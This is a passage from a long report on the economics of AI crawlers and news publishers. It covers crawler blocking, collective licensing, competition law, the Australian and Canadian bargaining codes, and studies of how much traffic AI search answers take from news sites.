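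Zhao and Berman found that traffic wasn't already falling faster at the sites that later blocked, and that 19 of the 24 made no other change to robots.txt at the time. When they assigned false blocking dates at random, they found no similar fall. These checks make coincidence less likely, but only six sites never blocked, so the comparison group is small.

It is also unclear how blocking could have reduced visits so quickly. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But blocking a training crawler affects only future models, which take months to build, and chatbots sent news sites very few visitors at the time. Something else that happened at large publishers that autumn may explain the drop.

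The effect also became statistically insignificant after about 20 weeks. Among sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic, the estimate was a gain of 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.3% loss to a 13.9% gain. The regional newspaper would rank in that group at best, so based on the study, it has little reason to expect a loss. If it did lose 7% of 100,000 monthly visits worth one cent each, it would lose $70 a month and would need to sell 17,500 fetches at $0.004 each to make that up.

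The main results use data from before Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024 and before ChatGPT had a search feature. Blocking a search crawler in 2026 could hurt a publisher more, because there are now more citations to lose. Zhao and Berman point out that a publisher might accept a short-term loss to negotiate a better licence later.

### Why one refusal achieves little

Suppose ten outlets cover the same national story, and access to the story is worth $100 to an AI company. If one outlet refuses access, the company loses almost nothing because it can use the other nine, but if all ten refuse, it loses the full $100. By bargaining together, the outlets might get half of that, or $5 each.

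But any one outlet could earn more by leaving the group. If nine outlets held out and the tenth offered the story for $20, the company would save money and the tenth would earn four times its $5 share. The other nine would get nothing. A collective refusal therefore works only if members expect one another to stick to it, or if something makes leaving unattractive.

The newspaper can withhold an exclusive, such as its water company investigation, without help from other publishers. It has almost no bargaining power alone over the national news that fills the rest of its pages, especially if the AI company already licenses Associated Press stories.

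Denmark is the clearest test of publishers bargaining together. The Danish Press Publications Collective Management Organisation represents almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster. According to the Reuters Institute, it reached interim agreements to license snippets to Google, Bing and other search engines, though it was still arguing with Google about the final price. Neither it nor any of its members had a deal with OpenAI, so it sued the company in February 2026. Bargaining together stopped OpenAI from signing only the largest Danish publisher, but it didn't make OpenAI pay. The Danish-language market is small, and an AI company can get much of the world's news in English.

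### The RSL Collective and SPUR

RSL launched the RSL Collective on 10 September 2025, alongside its standard for posting licence terms (RSL, 2025). The collective, which became the Internet Licensing Collective in November 2026, is a collective management organisation, a type of body long used in music. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) explains that members assign rights to such an organisation, which then acts as the licensor itself, whereas a licensing agent only acts for them. The organisation must also distribute royalties fairly and transparently.

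The collective appeals to AI companies because it is convenient. Leeds told Digiday that one agreement would give a company all the content it needed, and that he wanted to sign up enough publishers before approaching buyers. Membership grew from about 1,500 early in 2026 to more than 3,000 by November. A larger collective can withhold more content, and a small newspaper can join without paying for its own negotiations.

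The collective has announced only one buyer so far, Yahoo. The same day, the consultancy Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The estimate used the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which haven't taken a licence. In April, an RSL executive told WAN-IFRA, the publishers' association, that AI licensing was a "$100 billion opportunity". Yahoo's fee is undisclosed, so it can't be used to check either figure.

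SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) takes a more cautious approach. It writes shared rules and technical standards but doesn't sell licences, and its members still make their own deals. The BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph* and Sky News founded it in February 2026. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026).

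SPUR's first standard, released that month, sets out how an AI company should record when it retrieves, uses, cites or displays an article, and how it should send those records to the publisher. Knowing how often an AI system uses its articles could help a publisher decide what to ask for in negotiations. But AI companies would first have to adopt the standard, and SPUR has no licences to withhold from those that don't.

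### Competition law limits joint bargaining

Publishers are competitors, so they can't simply agree on a price for crawlers. In the United States, newspapers that fixed a common price, or agreed to refuse OpenAI access, could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have let news publishers bargain jointly with large platforms. Congress considered several versions from 2018 onwards, but none became law.

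American music collectives show what the law allows. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that a blanket licence covering thousands of composers wasn't automatically illegal price-fixing. It reasoned that negotiating with every composer was impractical and that buyers could still approach composers individually. The two largest collectives also operate under court orders dating from 1941, and a judge can set the fee if a collective and a buyer can't agree.

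The Internet Licensing Collective probably benefits from the same reasoning, since members can opt out of a particular licence and sell their content themselves. But that freedom also weakens the collective. If OpenAI doesn't like the collective's price, it can approach only the ten members it wants most. A collective that stopped members from making separate deals would have more power over OpenAI, but a court would be more likely to object.

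SPUR faces less legal risk because its members can agree on how to count uses without agreeing on what to charge. They would still have to be careful about sharing the terms of their own deals.

Australia makes it easier for small businesses to bargain as a group. Since 2021, those with annual turnover below A$10 million have been able to do so after filing a short notice with the competition regulator. The regulator also allowed members of Country Press Australia, an association of regional newspapers, to negotiate jointly with Google and Facebook.

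### The position of small and local outlets

Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are in the worst position in this market. Large publishers can afford lawyers, and the smallest sites mostly want people to find them. A mid-sized publisher such as a regional newspaper employs reporters whose work is worth protecting, but the income from a licence might not cover the cost of negotiating it.

Local news is hard to replace, which gives a local newspaper some bargaining power, but few people ask about it. If ChatGPT used the newspaper's articles to answer 3,000 questions a month and OpenAI paid one cent for each, the newspaper would earn $30 a month. Even if the newspaper were the only one covering the town and could charge five times as much, $150 a month wouldn't pay for much reporting. OpenAI could also leave those questions unanswered without losing many users.

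A small newspaper therefore has the most to gain from arrangements that need no individual negotiation, such as Google's pilot, the collective or a posted price. It may also gain from a law that requires large companies to bargain.

### Laws that made platforms pay in Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada passed such laws before AI answers became common. Both targeted search engines and social networks, which publishers said profited from linking to news and showing short extracts.

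| | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Law | News Media Bargaining Code, 2021 | Online News Act, 2023 |
| Who must bargain | Any platform the Treasurer designates | Platforms with a large bargaining advantage over news businesses |
| If talks fail | An arbitrator chooses one side's final offer | An arbitrator chooses one side's final offer |
| Google's response | Deals with individual publishers | C$100 million a year, rising with inflation |
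| Meta's response | Blocked news for about a week, then signed deals | Removed news from Facebook and Instagram |

Final-offer arbitration discourages extreme demands because the arbitrator must pick one side's offer. Suppose a newspaper asks for $50,000, a platform offers $5,000, and the arbitrator thinks $20,000 would be fair. The arbitrator would choose $5,000 because it is closer. The newspaper would have won if it had asked for $30,000. A small publisher can therefore get a reasonable price even when the platform would lose little without its content.

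In Australia, the threat of designation was enough to get platforms to make deals with publishers. Rod Sims, who led the competition regulator at the time, put the deals' value at more than A$200 million a year. But the government hadn't designated any platform, and in March 2024 Meta announced that it wouldn't renew its agreements. Some smaller outlets never had an agreement with Meta. It refused to make a deal with *The Conversation*, for example, although Google made one.

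Meta went further in Canada and began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in August 2023, before the law took effect, so that it would have no duty to bargain. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two services. Early traffic data showed almost no change in how much Canadians used Facebook. Meta could refuse to bargain because removing news hurt it far less than it hurt publishers.

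Google had also threatened to remove Canadian news, but it agreed to pay in November 2023. A search engine is noticeably worse without news, whereas people mostly visit Facebook for other reasons. Google pays a single organisation, the Canadian Journalism Collective, which divides most of the money by how many journalists each outlet employs. This is better for local newspapers with reporters than paying for clicks would be, and it gives nothing extra to sites that rewrite other people's stories.

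### What carries over to AI companies

An AI company would probably find it harder than Meta to give up news altogether. People ask assistants about elections, wars and local services, and Anthropic's deal for election results suggests that up-to-date answers are worth paying for. If AI assistants send publishers few readers, publishers would also have less to lose than they did on Facebook.

When Meta removed news, Canadians could no longer share newspaper articles on Facebook. But if OpenAI removed Canadian newspapers from ChatGPT, it could still get many of the same facts from other sites, though it would lose more on stories that only newspapers had covered.

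The laws would also need a different trigger to cover training. Both deal with platforms that make news available to the public by reproducing it or linking to it, but a model may have been trained on a newspaper's entire archive without showing anyone an article. Australia's Treasurer could perhaps designate an AI search service under the existing code, but payment for past training would be much harder to cover.

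Australia's response to Meta may be the more useful model. In December 2024 the government proposed a News Bargaining Incentive, a charge that large platforms would owe whether or not they carried news, but could reduce by paying publishers. Under a similar charge for AI companies, a company couldn't avoid paying by removing newspapers from its chatbot. The rules for the reduction would matter to regional newspapers, because if all deals counted equally, an AI company could sign only two or three national publishers.

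## How much traffic AI answers take from publishers

Estimates of publishers' losses from AI answers range from about 5% to nearly 90%, partly because some measure clicks per search, some measure visits to a site, and a few measure revenue. A fall in clicks per search usually means a smaller fall in visits, and the effect on revenue depends on which visits are lost.

Suppose the regional newspaper would get 100,000 visits a month if Google had no AI Overviews. Google searches would supply 30,000 of those visits, including 12,000 from searches that now show an overview. If overviews remove 40% of the 12,000, the newspaper loses 4,800 visits, which is 16% of its search visits and just under 5% of all its visits. At one cent per visit, it loses $48 a month. If the newspaper also earns money from print sales and existing subscribers, its total income falls by less than 5% at first. It may lose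 more later because some of the missing visitors would have subscribed.

### Searches with and without an AI summary

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that people clicked a search result on 8% of visits to result pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after visiting a page with an overview (26%) than after visiting a page without one (16%).

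These figures show an association, because Google chose which searches got an overview. Someone who asks what year the water company opened wants one fact and may not click on anything, whatever Google shows, while someone who types the newspaper's name almost certainly will. If Google mostly puts overviews above simple factual questions, searches with overviews would lead to fewer clicks even if the overviews had no effect. The gap remained when Chapekis and colleagues accounted for each query's length and wording and each person's habits. But wording is a rough guide to how much someone wanted to read, and the researchers make no causal claim.

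Google said the Pew study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reports. The complaint about the queries looks weak, since they were whatever a fairly representative panel typed. But the method does have a flaw, because Pew recorded the searches in March and collected the result pages on 10 and 11 April, by which time some pages may have gained or lost an overview. Random errors like this would make searches with and without overviews look more alike, so the true gap could be larger than the one Pew found.

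Ahrefs, which sells software for tracking search rankings, found a bigger difference. Its *New Research* compared December 2023 with December 2025 for 150,000 search terms that trigger overviews and 150,000 informational ones that don't. Overviews were associated with a 58% lower click-through rate (the share of a link's appearances that lead to a click) for the top-ranking page, up from 34.5% in Ahrefs' April 2025 study. This is also a correlation, and it covers only the top result on desktop computers, so it doesn't support the press release's headline that overviews "Cost Websites 58% of Their Clicks".

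Seer Interactive, a search marketing agency, reported that click-through rates on queries with AI overviews fell by 61% between mid-2024 and September 2025. According to MediaPost's *Google AI Overviews Drive CTRs Down*, the sample covered 3,119 informational queries from 42 organisations, with 25.1 million appearances in unpaid results. But Seer Interactive also found that rates on queries without overviews fell by 41% in the year to September 2025. If rates would have fallen by 41% anyway, overviews would explain a further drop of about a third from that lower level, though the two periods don't match exactly.

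A click-through rate can also fall without any loss of clicks if Google shows a link more often. WrittenlyHub's *The 61% AI Overview CTR Drop Isn't What It Looks Like* attributes one sharp drop in Seer Interactive's data to such an increase. It also describes Seer's larger April 2026 study of 53 brands and 5.47 million queries, which found that click-through rates on informational queries without overviews rose from 2.93% to 3.97% during 2025. Seer's earlier sample had shown a fall over much of the same period, so the results seem to depend heavily on whose data Seer uses.

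Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject, since companies that worry about losing clicks are more likely to buy their services.

### A randomised experiment

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), which chose at random who would see overviews. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension. For two weeks in January and February 2026, one group used Google as usual. For a second group, the extension removed any overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the space. A third group had to use Google's AI Mode instead.

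The table gives the results for the two main groups from the April draft. "Clicks" are clicks on unpaid links to outside websites.

| Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, where Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Clicks per search, overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Clicks per search, where Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
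| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Share of all searches with no click | 60% | 50% |

Overviews reduced clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared, a figure revised in June to 39.8%. As a check, the fourth row compares the two groups on searches without an overview, where the extension changed nothing, and they clicked about equally often. More than 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, so knowing the experiment's purpose is unlikely to have affected their behavior.

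Across all searches, people who saw overviews clicked 19% less. Part of that difference comes from searches without overviews, where the groups differed slightly by chance. Without that part, the loss is about 16%. Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches, so the total loss will grow if Google shows them more often. Both groups made nearly the same number of searches, so extra searching didn't make up for the lost clicks.

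UCLA Anderson Review reports an estimate that 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside site. AI can't be responsible for all of those, since half of the searches in the experiment led to no outside click even when the extension hid the overviews (last row).

Google has argued that the remaining clicks are "higher-quality" because they come from people more interested in what they find. If overviews mainly removed careless visits, the extra visits in the group without them should have been shorter. PPC Land reports that the two groups spent similar amounts of time on the sites they visited, and were about equally likely to leave within ten seconds or press the back button. Time on a page is hard to measure accurately, but all three measures are evidence against Google's claim. People also rated Google's results about equally with and without overviews.

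Links inside the overviews replaced few of the lost visits. Agarwal and Sen write in an article about the revised results that these links accounted for about 8% of all clicks.

AI Mode may take more traffic from websites. People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.52 for those using Google as usual. But many people in the AI Mode group left the study or installed software to bypass AI Mode, and those who stayed may not be typical. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat the result as exploratory.

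The experiment covered only desktop computers and lasted two weeks, so it can't show what happens on phones or how habits change over several years. It also counted clicks to all websites together, and news sites may have lost more or less than the average.

### What happened to Wikipedia

Google introduced AI overviews for all US users in May 2024 but didn't bring them to Germany or France that year. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this difference to estimate how the overviews affected visits to Wikipedia. It compares monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with visits to their German versions from December 2023 to December 2024, and makes the same comparison with French.

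Average search visits to the English articles fell by about 16% after May. Visits to the German versions fell by about 11%, although most German readers had no overviews, so most of the English fall probably had other causes, such as the time of year. After allowing for these causes, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that overviews reduced English search visits by 5.45% using the German versions as the comparison and by 4.82% using the French. They found no significant effect when they repeated the analysis as if overviews had started in March 2024, which makes it less likely that English visits were already falling faster than the others before overviews began.

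The Wikipedia estimate is much smaller than the experiment's 38%, but it covers all search visits from all countries, while the 38% applies only to searches with an overview. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole fall, their search visits dropped by about 13%, not far below the experiment's 16%. This calculation is rough because overviews reached some other countries later in 2024.

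Wikipedia may also differ from a newspaper. Overviews can easily repeat the kind of facts its articles supply, but they cite it unusually often. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a separate study in which Reddit communities became more active after overviews arrived. Overviews also cite Reddit frequently, so they may help some of the sites they draw on.

### Visits to news sites

Measurements of news sites show much larger falls in search traffic, but they include falls from all causes, not just AI answers. Most of these measurements come from Chartbeat, which counts page views for publishers that use its software, or Similarweb, which estimates visits using data from outside the sites.

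| Data | Period | Visits from search | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartbeat, more than 2,500 news sites | November 2024 to November 2025 | −33% (Google) | Not given |
| Chartbeat, publishers worldwide | December 2024 to December 2025 | −34% (Google) | −6% (2024 to 2025) |
| Chartbeat, hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% (Google) | Not given |
| Similarweb, 50 largest US news sites | July 2024 to July 2026 | −42% (all search engines) | −37% |

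The first row comes from the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*, and the second from Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the latest Chartbeat figure and reports that the fall was twice as steep as in the previous year. The two years' declines together imply that publishers lost about half of their visits from Google Search.

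Publishers made up for some of this lost traffic elsewhere. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, reports that more readers came directly, through links on the publisher's own site or through private messages. Axios described the 6% fall in total page views as normal for a year without a major election.

The Similarweb figures are worse. Monthly visits to the 50 sites fell from 4.9 billion to 3.1 billion, according to an analysis by the trade publication Press Gazette, summarised in *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Press Gazette chose the sites that were largest in July 2026, which left out any that had lost enough readers to drop off the list, so losses among the leading sites of 2024 may be greater.

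Yet search supplied about 30% of these sites' visits in July 2026, almost the same share as three years earlier. AI Overviews directly affect only visits from search, so if they were the main cause of the decline, search's share would have dropped noticeably. If that average share also applies to the 50 sites' combined traffic, search accounts for a little over a third of the lost visits, and visits from other sources also fell by about a third.

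Growth in Google's Discover feed, which suggests articles to people on their phones, can hide a fall in traffic from ordinary search. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search* found that search supplied 19% of traffic to 565 US and UK news publishers in July 2025, little changed since 2019. But that figure includes Discover, which had grown as ordinary search shrank. By February 2026, Discover supplied 14.9% of page views worldwide and Google Search 5.8%, according to PPC Land. Page views give search a smaller share than visits do, because someone who arrives from Google and reads three articles adds only one page view to search's total.

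Some publishers report very large losses. DMG Media, the owner of the *Daily Mail*, told the British competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure is a worst case, and DMG Media wanted the regulator to act. In November, Ziff Davis said that its unpaid visits from Google had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). A survey of premium publishers found a median fall of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025 (cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026).

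### From lost visits to lost revenue

There is much less evidence about revenue. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that an ad-funded site might earn 0.9 to 3.1 cents per page view. At those rates, the newspaper's 4,800 lost visits would cost it $43 to $149 a month if each visitor read one page. Wikipedia carries no advertising, so this illustrates what a similar fall would cost another publisher.

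Some publishers have lost far more. The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, though changes in the advertising market could also have contributed. By contrast, a newspaper whose subscribers open its app every morning may lose many search visitors before its income changes much. Agarwal and Sen point out that visits also help publishers win subscribers and learn what readers want, so advertising rates alone understate the cost of losing them.

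### Other reasons for the decline

Some of the falls look larger because they are measured from months of major political news, when traffic was high and would have fallen afterwards even without AI. Similarweb's total for the largest US sites peaked in July 2024, when a gunman shot Donald Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential election. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, measure a fall of about 30% in visits to top news sites from November 2024, the month of the election, to August 2026.

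Chartbeat's data show the same problem. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google Search referrals fell by a third in the year to November 2025 but were only 21% below their May 2023 level. Referrals must therefore have been about 18% above that level in November 2024. Publishers did lose those visits, but part of the loss reversed this earlier gain.

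Social networks also send fewer readers. The Reuters Institute reported in January 2025 that visits to news sites from Facebook had fallen by two-thirds in two years. Many people now watch news on YouTube or TikTok without visiting a newspaper's site. In the institute's 2025 survey, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. These changes help explain why visits from sources other than search fell so much.

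Changes to Google's rankings also affect search visits, and their effect is hard to separate from that of AI answers. In May 2024, the same month overviews reached all US users, Google began penalising sites for hosting other companies' coupon pages, which several large news publishers did. Some losses also began before that US launch. UCLA Anderson Review reports that *Business Insider* lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025. Publishers' own decisions may matter as well. Zhao and Berman linked blocking AI crawlers to a fall of about 7% in visits.

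Even within search, overviews probably explain only part of the decline. The experiment suggests that they removed about 16% of clicks in early 2026, whereas publishers lost about half of their Google Search visits in two years. Overviews may reduce clicks more on news sites than on other sites, or more on phones. AI can also take readers in ways the experiment didn't measure. If someone asks ChatGPT about the water company's fine instead of searching Google, the lost visit doesn't appear in any figure for clicks per search. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research which found that people who adopted chatbots searched less and visited fewer small websites.

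AI answers have almost certainly reduced visits to news sites, but nobody has measured by how much. The evidence is enough to reject both Google's suggestion that publishers lose little of value and the assumption that AI caused the whole decline.

### Which news loses most

Overviews do the most harm to pages that answer a question. PPC Land reports that in the revised experiment, they clearly reduced clicks only on informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. The estimates for people who wanted a particular website or meant to buy something were too uncertain to show an effect. A newspaper's guide to school holidays or explanation of a new tax is therefore more exposed than its home page, which readers often find by searching for the paper's name. An investigation is probably less exposed than the guide but more exposed than the home page.

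Small publishers have lost a larger share of their search traffic than big ones. According to Axios, search referrals fell over two years by 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% for those with 10,000 to 100,000, and 22% for larger ones. The regional newspaper, with 100,000 visits a month, would probably be in the smallest group. Better-known publishers have more readers who come directly or search for them by name. But the figures cover web publishers of all kinds and include every cause of decline, so they don't prove that AI answers favour large newspapers.

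Large publishers can lose traffic too. CNN's visits from search fell by 61% between July 2024 and July 2026, the steepest drop among the ten largest US news sites. *The New York Times* had almost the same total traffic in July 2026 as three years earlier, and visits to Substack, which hosts newsletters, nearly tripled. Some readers have evidently moved to other publishers.

Ezra Eeman of WAN-IFRA told the Reuters Institute that smaller outlets can appear in AI answers when few other sources have the information. This could help a local paper, which might well be the main source cited about its town's water company, but a citation brings it readers only if people click the link.

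### What AI companies take and what they send back

Chatbots send publishers very few readers. Generative AI accounted for an average of 0.4% of visits to the 50 largest US news sites in July 2026. Its share was 0.2% for *The New York Times* and 1.7% for Reuters. Page views from ChatGPT links more than tripled during 2025, according to Axios, but all chatbots together still accounted for less than 1% of publishers' referred page views.

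Publishers often compare these visits with how much AI companies crawl. The crawl-to-referral ratio is the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visitor it sends back. Cloudflare's figures for July 2025 were about 38,000 for Anthropic, 1,100 for OpenAI, 195 for Perplexity and 5 for Google. These figures are more than a year old, and the ratios change quickly. Anthropic's was about 287,000 in January 2025.

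A ratio of 38,000 pages fetched per visitor sent shows that a company copies a great deal and sends almost nobody in return, but not that the publisher lost any readers. A training crawler may fetch a newspaper's whole archive when nobody has asked a question, so those fetches don't replace visits to the site. Crawlers also raise the ratio when they refetch unchanged pages. The visitor count may be too low as well, because people who tap a link in a phone app can arrive without any record of where they came from.

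Suppose one AI company fetches 100,000 of a newspaper's pages for training and sends it 10 visitors, a ratio of 10,000 pages per visitor. Another fetches 1,000 pages and uses them to answer questions from 5,000 people who would otherwise have visited the newspaper. It sends the newspaper 100 visitors, so its ratio is only 10, but the newspaper loses 4,900 visits.

Google, the clearest real example, had the lowest ratio of the four companies because its search engine still sends publishers so many readers. That also means it could take the most readers away from publishers by answering readers' questions itself.

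## Whether lost traffic justifies a charge

Publishers that lose readers to AI answers have an obvious reason to want money from AI companies. It is harder to show that AI companies ought to pay, since new technology takes customers from established businesses all the time. The usual case for payment concerns the supply of reporting, and it has four steps:

1. Reporting is expensive to produce and cheap to copy.
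2. AI answers replace some of the visits that paid for it.
3. Publishers with less income will produce less reporting.
4. Readers will then be worse informed, and AI companies will have less to build answers from.

If all four are right, a payment that keeps reporters at work could benefit even the companies that make it.

### Testing the incentive argument

News outlets were already copying each other quickly before chatbots. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2019), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, found that a quarter of news stories reappeared elsewhere online in under four minutes. But outlets with original content tended to draw more viewers, which gave them some reason to keep reporting. AI answers may weaken that incentive, because someone who learns from ChatGPT that a water company has paid a fine may never visit the newspaper that first reported it.

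*The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) describes news as a public good. A resident who hears about a newspaper's investigation from a neighbour benefits without paying, so newspapers never earned close to the full value of their work. Selling readers' attention to advertisers was a "peculiar, but workable" way round the problem, but it depended on people visiting the newspapers' sites.

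There is good evidence that AI answers reduce traffic to websites. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Google's AI overviews removed about two-fifths of clicks on the searches where they appeared. News aggregators have sometimes led people to read more news overall, and AI answers might do the same, but chatbots send publishers so few readers that any such gain must be small so far.

The best evidence for the third step comes from the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that reached different American counties at different times between 1995 and 2009. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2025) uses those dates to compare newspapers that relied heavily on classified ads with those that relied on them less. After Craigslist arrived, the papers that relied heavily on classifieds cut newsroom staff, including editors who covered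 politics, published less political news and lost readers. Classifieds had supplied about 30% of newspapers' revenue on average, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*, and the cuts largely spared sports and entertainment writers.

So lost income does reduce reporting, including, it seems, the kind that matters most to voters. But losing classified ads was a much bigger loss than the 5% of visits that the regional newspaper in the earlier example loses to overviews.

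Zhao and Berman looked for similar cuts after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and didn't find them. Large newspapers advertised fewer jobs of all kinds, but editorial vacancies fell more slowly than the rest. The newspapers did show some signs of thinner output. Compared with big retail sites, their pages had 31% fewer of the code tags that mark articles and sections, and 68% more interactive elements such as buttons and forms. The tags are a rough measure, though, because a redesign can remove them without removing any journalism. The main study period also ends before Google launched AI Overviews. Nobody has shown that AI answers have already reduced reporting, though it is plausible that they will.

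The fourth step takes longest to play out, because readers gain from quick answers before they lose any reporting. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, the amount of new reporting depends on the share of news-reading time people spend directly with publishers. With the settings used for their charts, a fall in that share from 80% to 60% immediately cuts new reporting by a quarter. News then becomes scarcer and somewhat more valuable, so reporting recovers a little and settles about a fifth below its old level. If the share falls below about half, reporting can't sustain itself at any level, and the supply eventually falls to zero.

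These settings are illustrations, and the model leaves out subscriptions. Li (2025), in *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem”*, points out that the model doesn't show how large the effects might be in practice. But the model suggests that publishers could lose more visits as AI becomes more reliable, because AI's mistakes give people a reason to check the original article.

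### The corpus erosion model

In *When Search Eats the Web* (August 2026), Peyronnet examines what happens to the pages that remain open to crawlers, comparing them to a fishery that anyone can exploit and nobody pays to maintain. The paper's central quantity is the extraction rate, the fraction of a page's value that an AI search engine keeps without sending a visitor back. The rate is zero for a traditional search engine and 100% when the AI's answer replaces every visit.

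Some publishers respond by closing their sites to crawlers and relying on subscriptions, licences and direct readers. In Peyronnet's numerical example, a publisher of the highest quality earns $1 from search visits when AI extracts nothing. If it closes its site to crawlers, it earns 60 cents from the other sources but pays a fixed cost of 30 cents, which leaves it with 30 cents. A publisher of half that quality earns half as much either way but pays the same fixed cost, so closing leaves it with nothing.

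| Publisher | Open, 50% extraction | Open, 72% extraction | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quality | 50 cents | 28 cents | 30 cents |
| Half that quality | 25 cents | 14 cents | Nothing |

At 50%, both publishers stay open to AI crawlers, but at 72% the better one earns more by closing, while the other still has no better option than staying open. The best publishers therefore close first, which lowers the average quality of the content AI can crawl for free.

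The second response, from publishers that stay open, is to produce less because they earn less. The third is to move towards content that goes out of date quickly, such as live data, because AI extracts most from pages that stay useful for years. The open corpus then needs more new material to stay the same size, while publishers can afford to produce less.

In the example, the corpus settles at 92% of its maximum size if AI extracts nothing, 67% at an extraction rate of 50%, and 33% at a rate of 70%. Above a rate of about 74%, content goes out of date faster than new content replaces it, and the corpus disappears.

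A single AI company that planned for the long run would stop at about 54%, because a shrinking corpus would hurt it too. The rate rises to about 62% with two companies and 72% with fifty, because a company that holds back bears the full loss but shares the benefit with its competitors. Companies can't detect the problem from user satisfaction, given the model's assumption that people always prefer more complete answers from whatever corpus exists.

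Payment per crawl makes staying open more attractive. At 72% extraction, a 5-cent payment would raise the best publisher's income to 33 cents, more than it earns by closing. But the weaker publisher would stay open without payment, so paying it doesn't make more pages available. Peyronnet warns that a price favours good content only if the AI company can estimate what a page is worth and refuses to pay more. A licence fee tied to how much new content a publisher produces would do more to renew the corpus. Under either payment, AI companies would still have an incentive to compete by extracting more, so Peyronnet also wants them to send more visitors back to publishers.

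In the model, easier blocking could also do harm if publishers have no way to sell access. If closing cost 10 cents instead of 30, the best publishers would start to leave at 50% extraction instead of 70%.

The collapse depends heavily on the assumption that income from search visits pays for all new content in the open corpus. But public broadcasters, volunteers and newspapers with loyal subscribers also publish open pages. If these sources added new content at just over a quarter of the rate that search income supports when AI extracts nothing, and Peyronnet's other numbers stayed the same, a small corpus would survive even 100% extraction. Publishers that close their pages also keep reporting, so the collapse in the model is a loss of free access to their work.

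Peyronnet chose the numbers in the example to show all three responses at once and didn't estimate them from data. If the extraction rate were 16%, roughly the share of all clicks that overviews removed in the experiment, the corpus would shrink by only about 5%. The model is a good explanation of how things could go wrong, but it can't show that they are close to going wrong.

### Competition and the use of facts

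The Craigslist evidence also supports the AI companies' case. Craigslist took income from newspapers, which then covered local politics less, yet it would be odd to say that Craigslist owed them a fee for offering people a better way to sell a sofa. Likewise, if ChatGPT offers people a better way to find out about a fine, the newspaper's loss doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI owes it money.

Craigslist could function without newspapers' work, but ChatGPT can't report the fine unless somebody has found out about it. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet distinguish a "competitive effect", in which a new service draws readers away, from a "theft effect", in which it does so using publishers' own information. The word "theft" assumes the point in dispute, but the distinction is useful because only the second effect supports a charge. Publishers therefore can't base the charge on all the readers they have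 lost to AI.

Another objection is that nobody owns facts. A local radio station can broadcast the findings of a newspaper's investigation without owing anything, and it would be hard to make AI companies pay for facts without making the station pay too. A charge for access avoids this difficulty because the newspaper sets a price for reading its page, and anyone who has read it may repeat the facts. This is fair to both sides, but an AI company that gets the story from the radio pays nothing, which limits what the charge can achieve.

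### Researchers, archives and new companies

Charging AI companies may harm people unconnected to them. In *Where CC Stands on Pay-to-Crawl*, published in December 2025, Creative Commons accepts that payment could keep pages public that publishers would otherwise put behind stricter paywalls. But it fears that publishers could use pay-to-crawl systems to make excessive profits at readers' expense, without necessarily paying the people who created the work.

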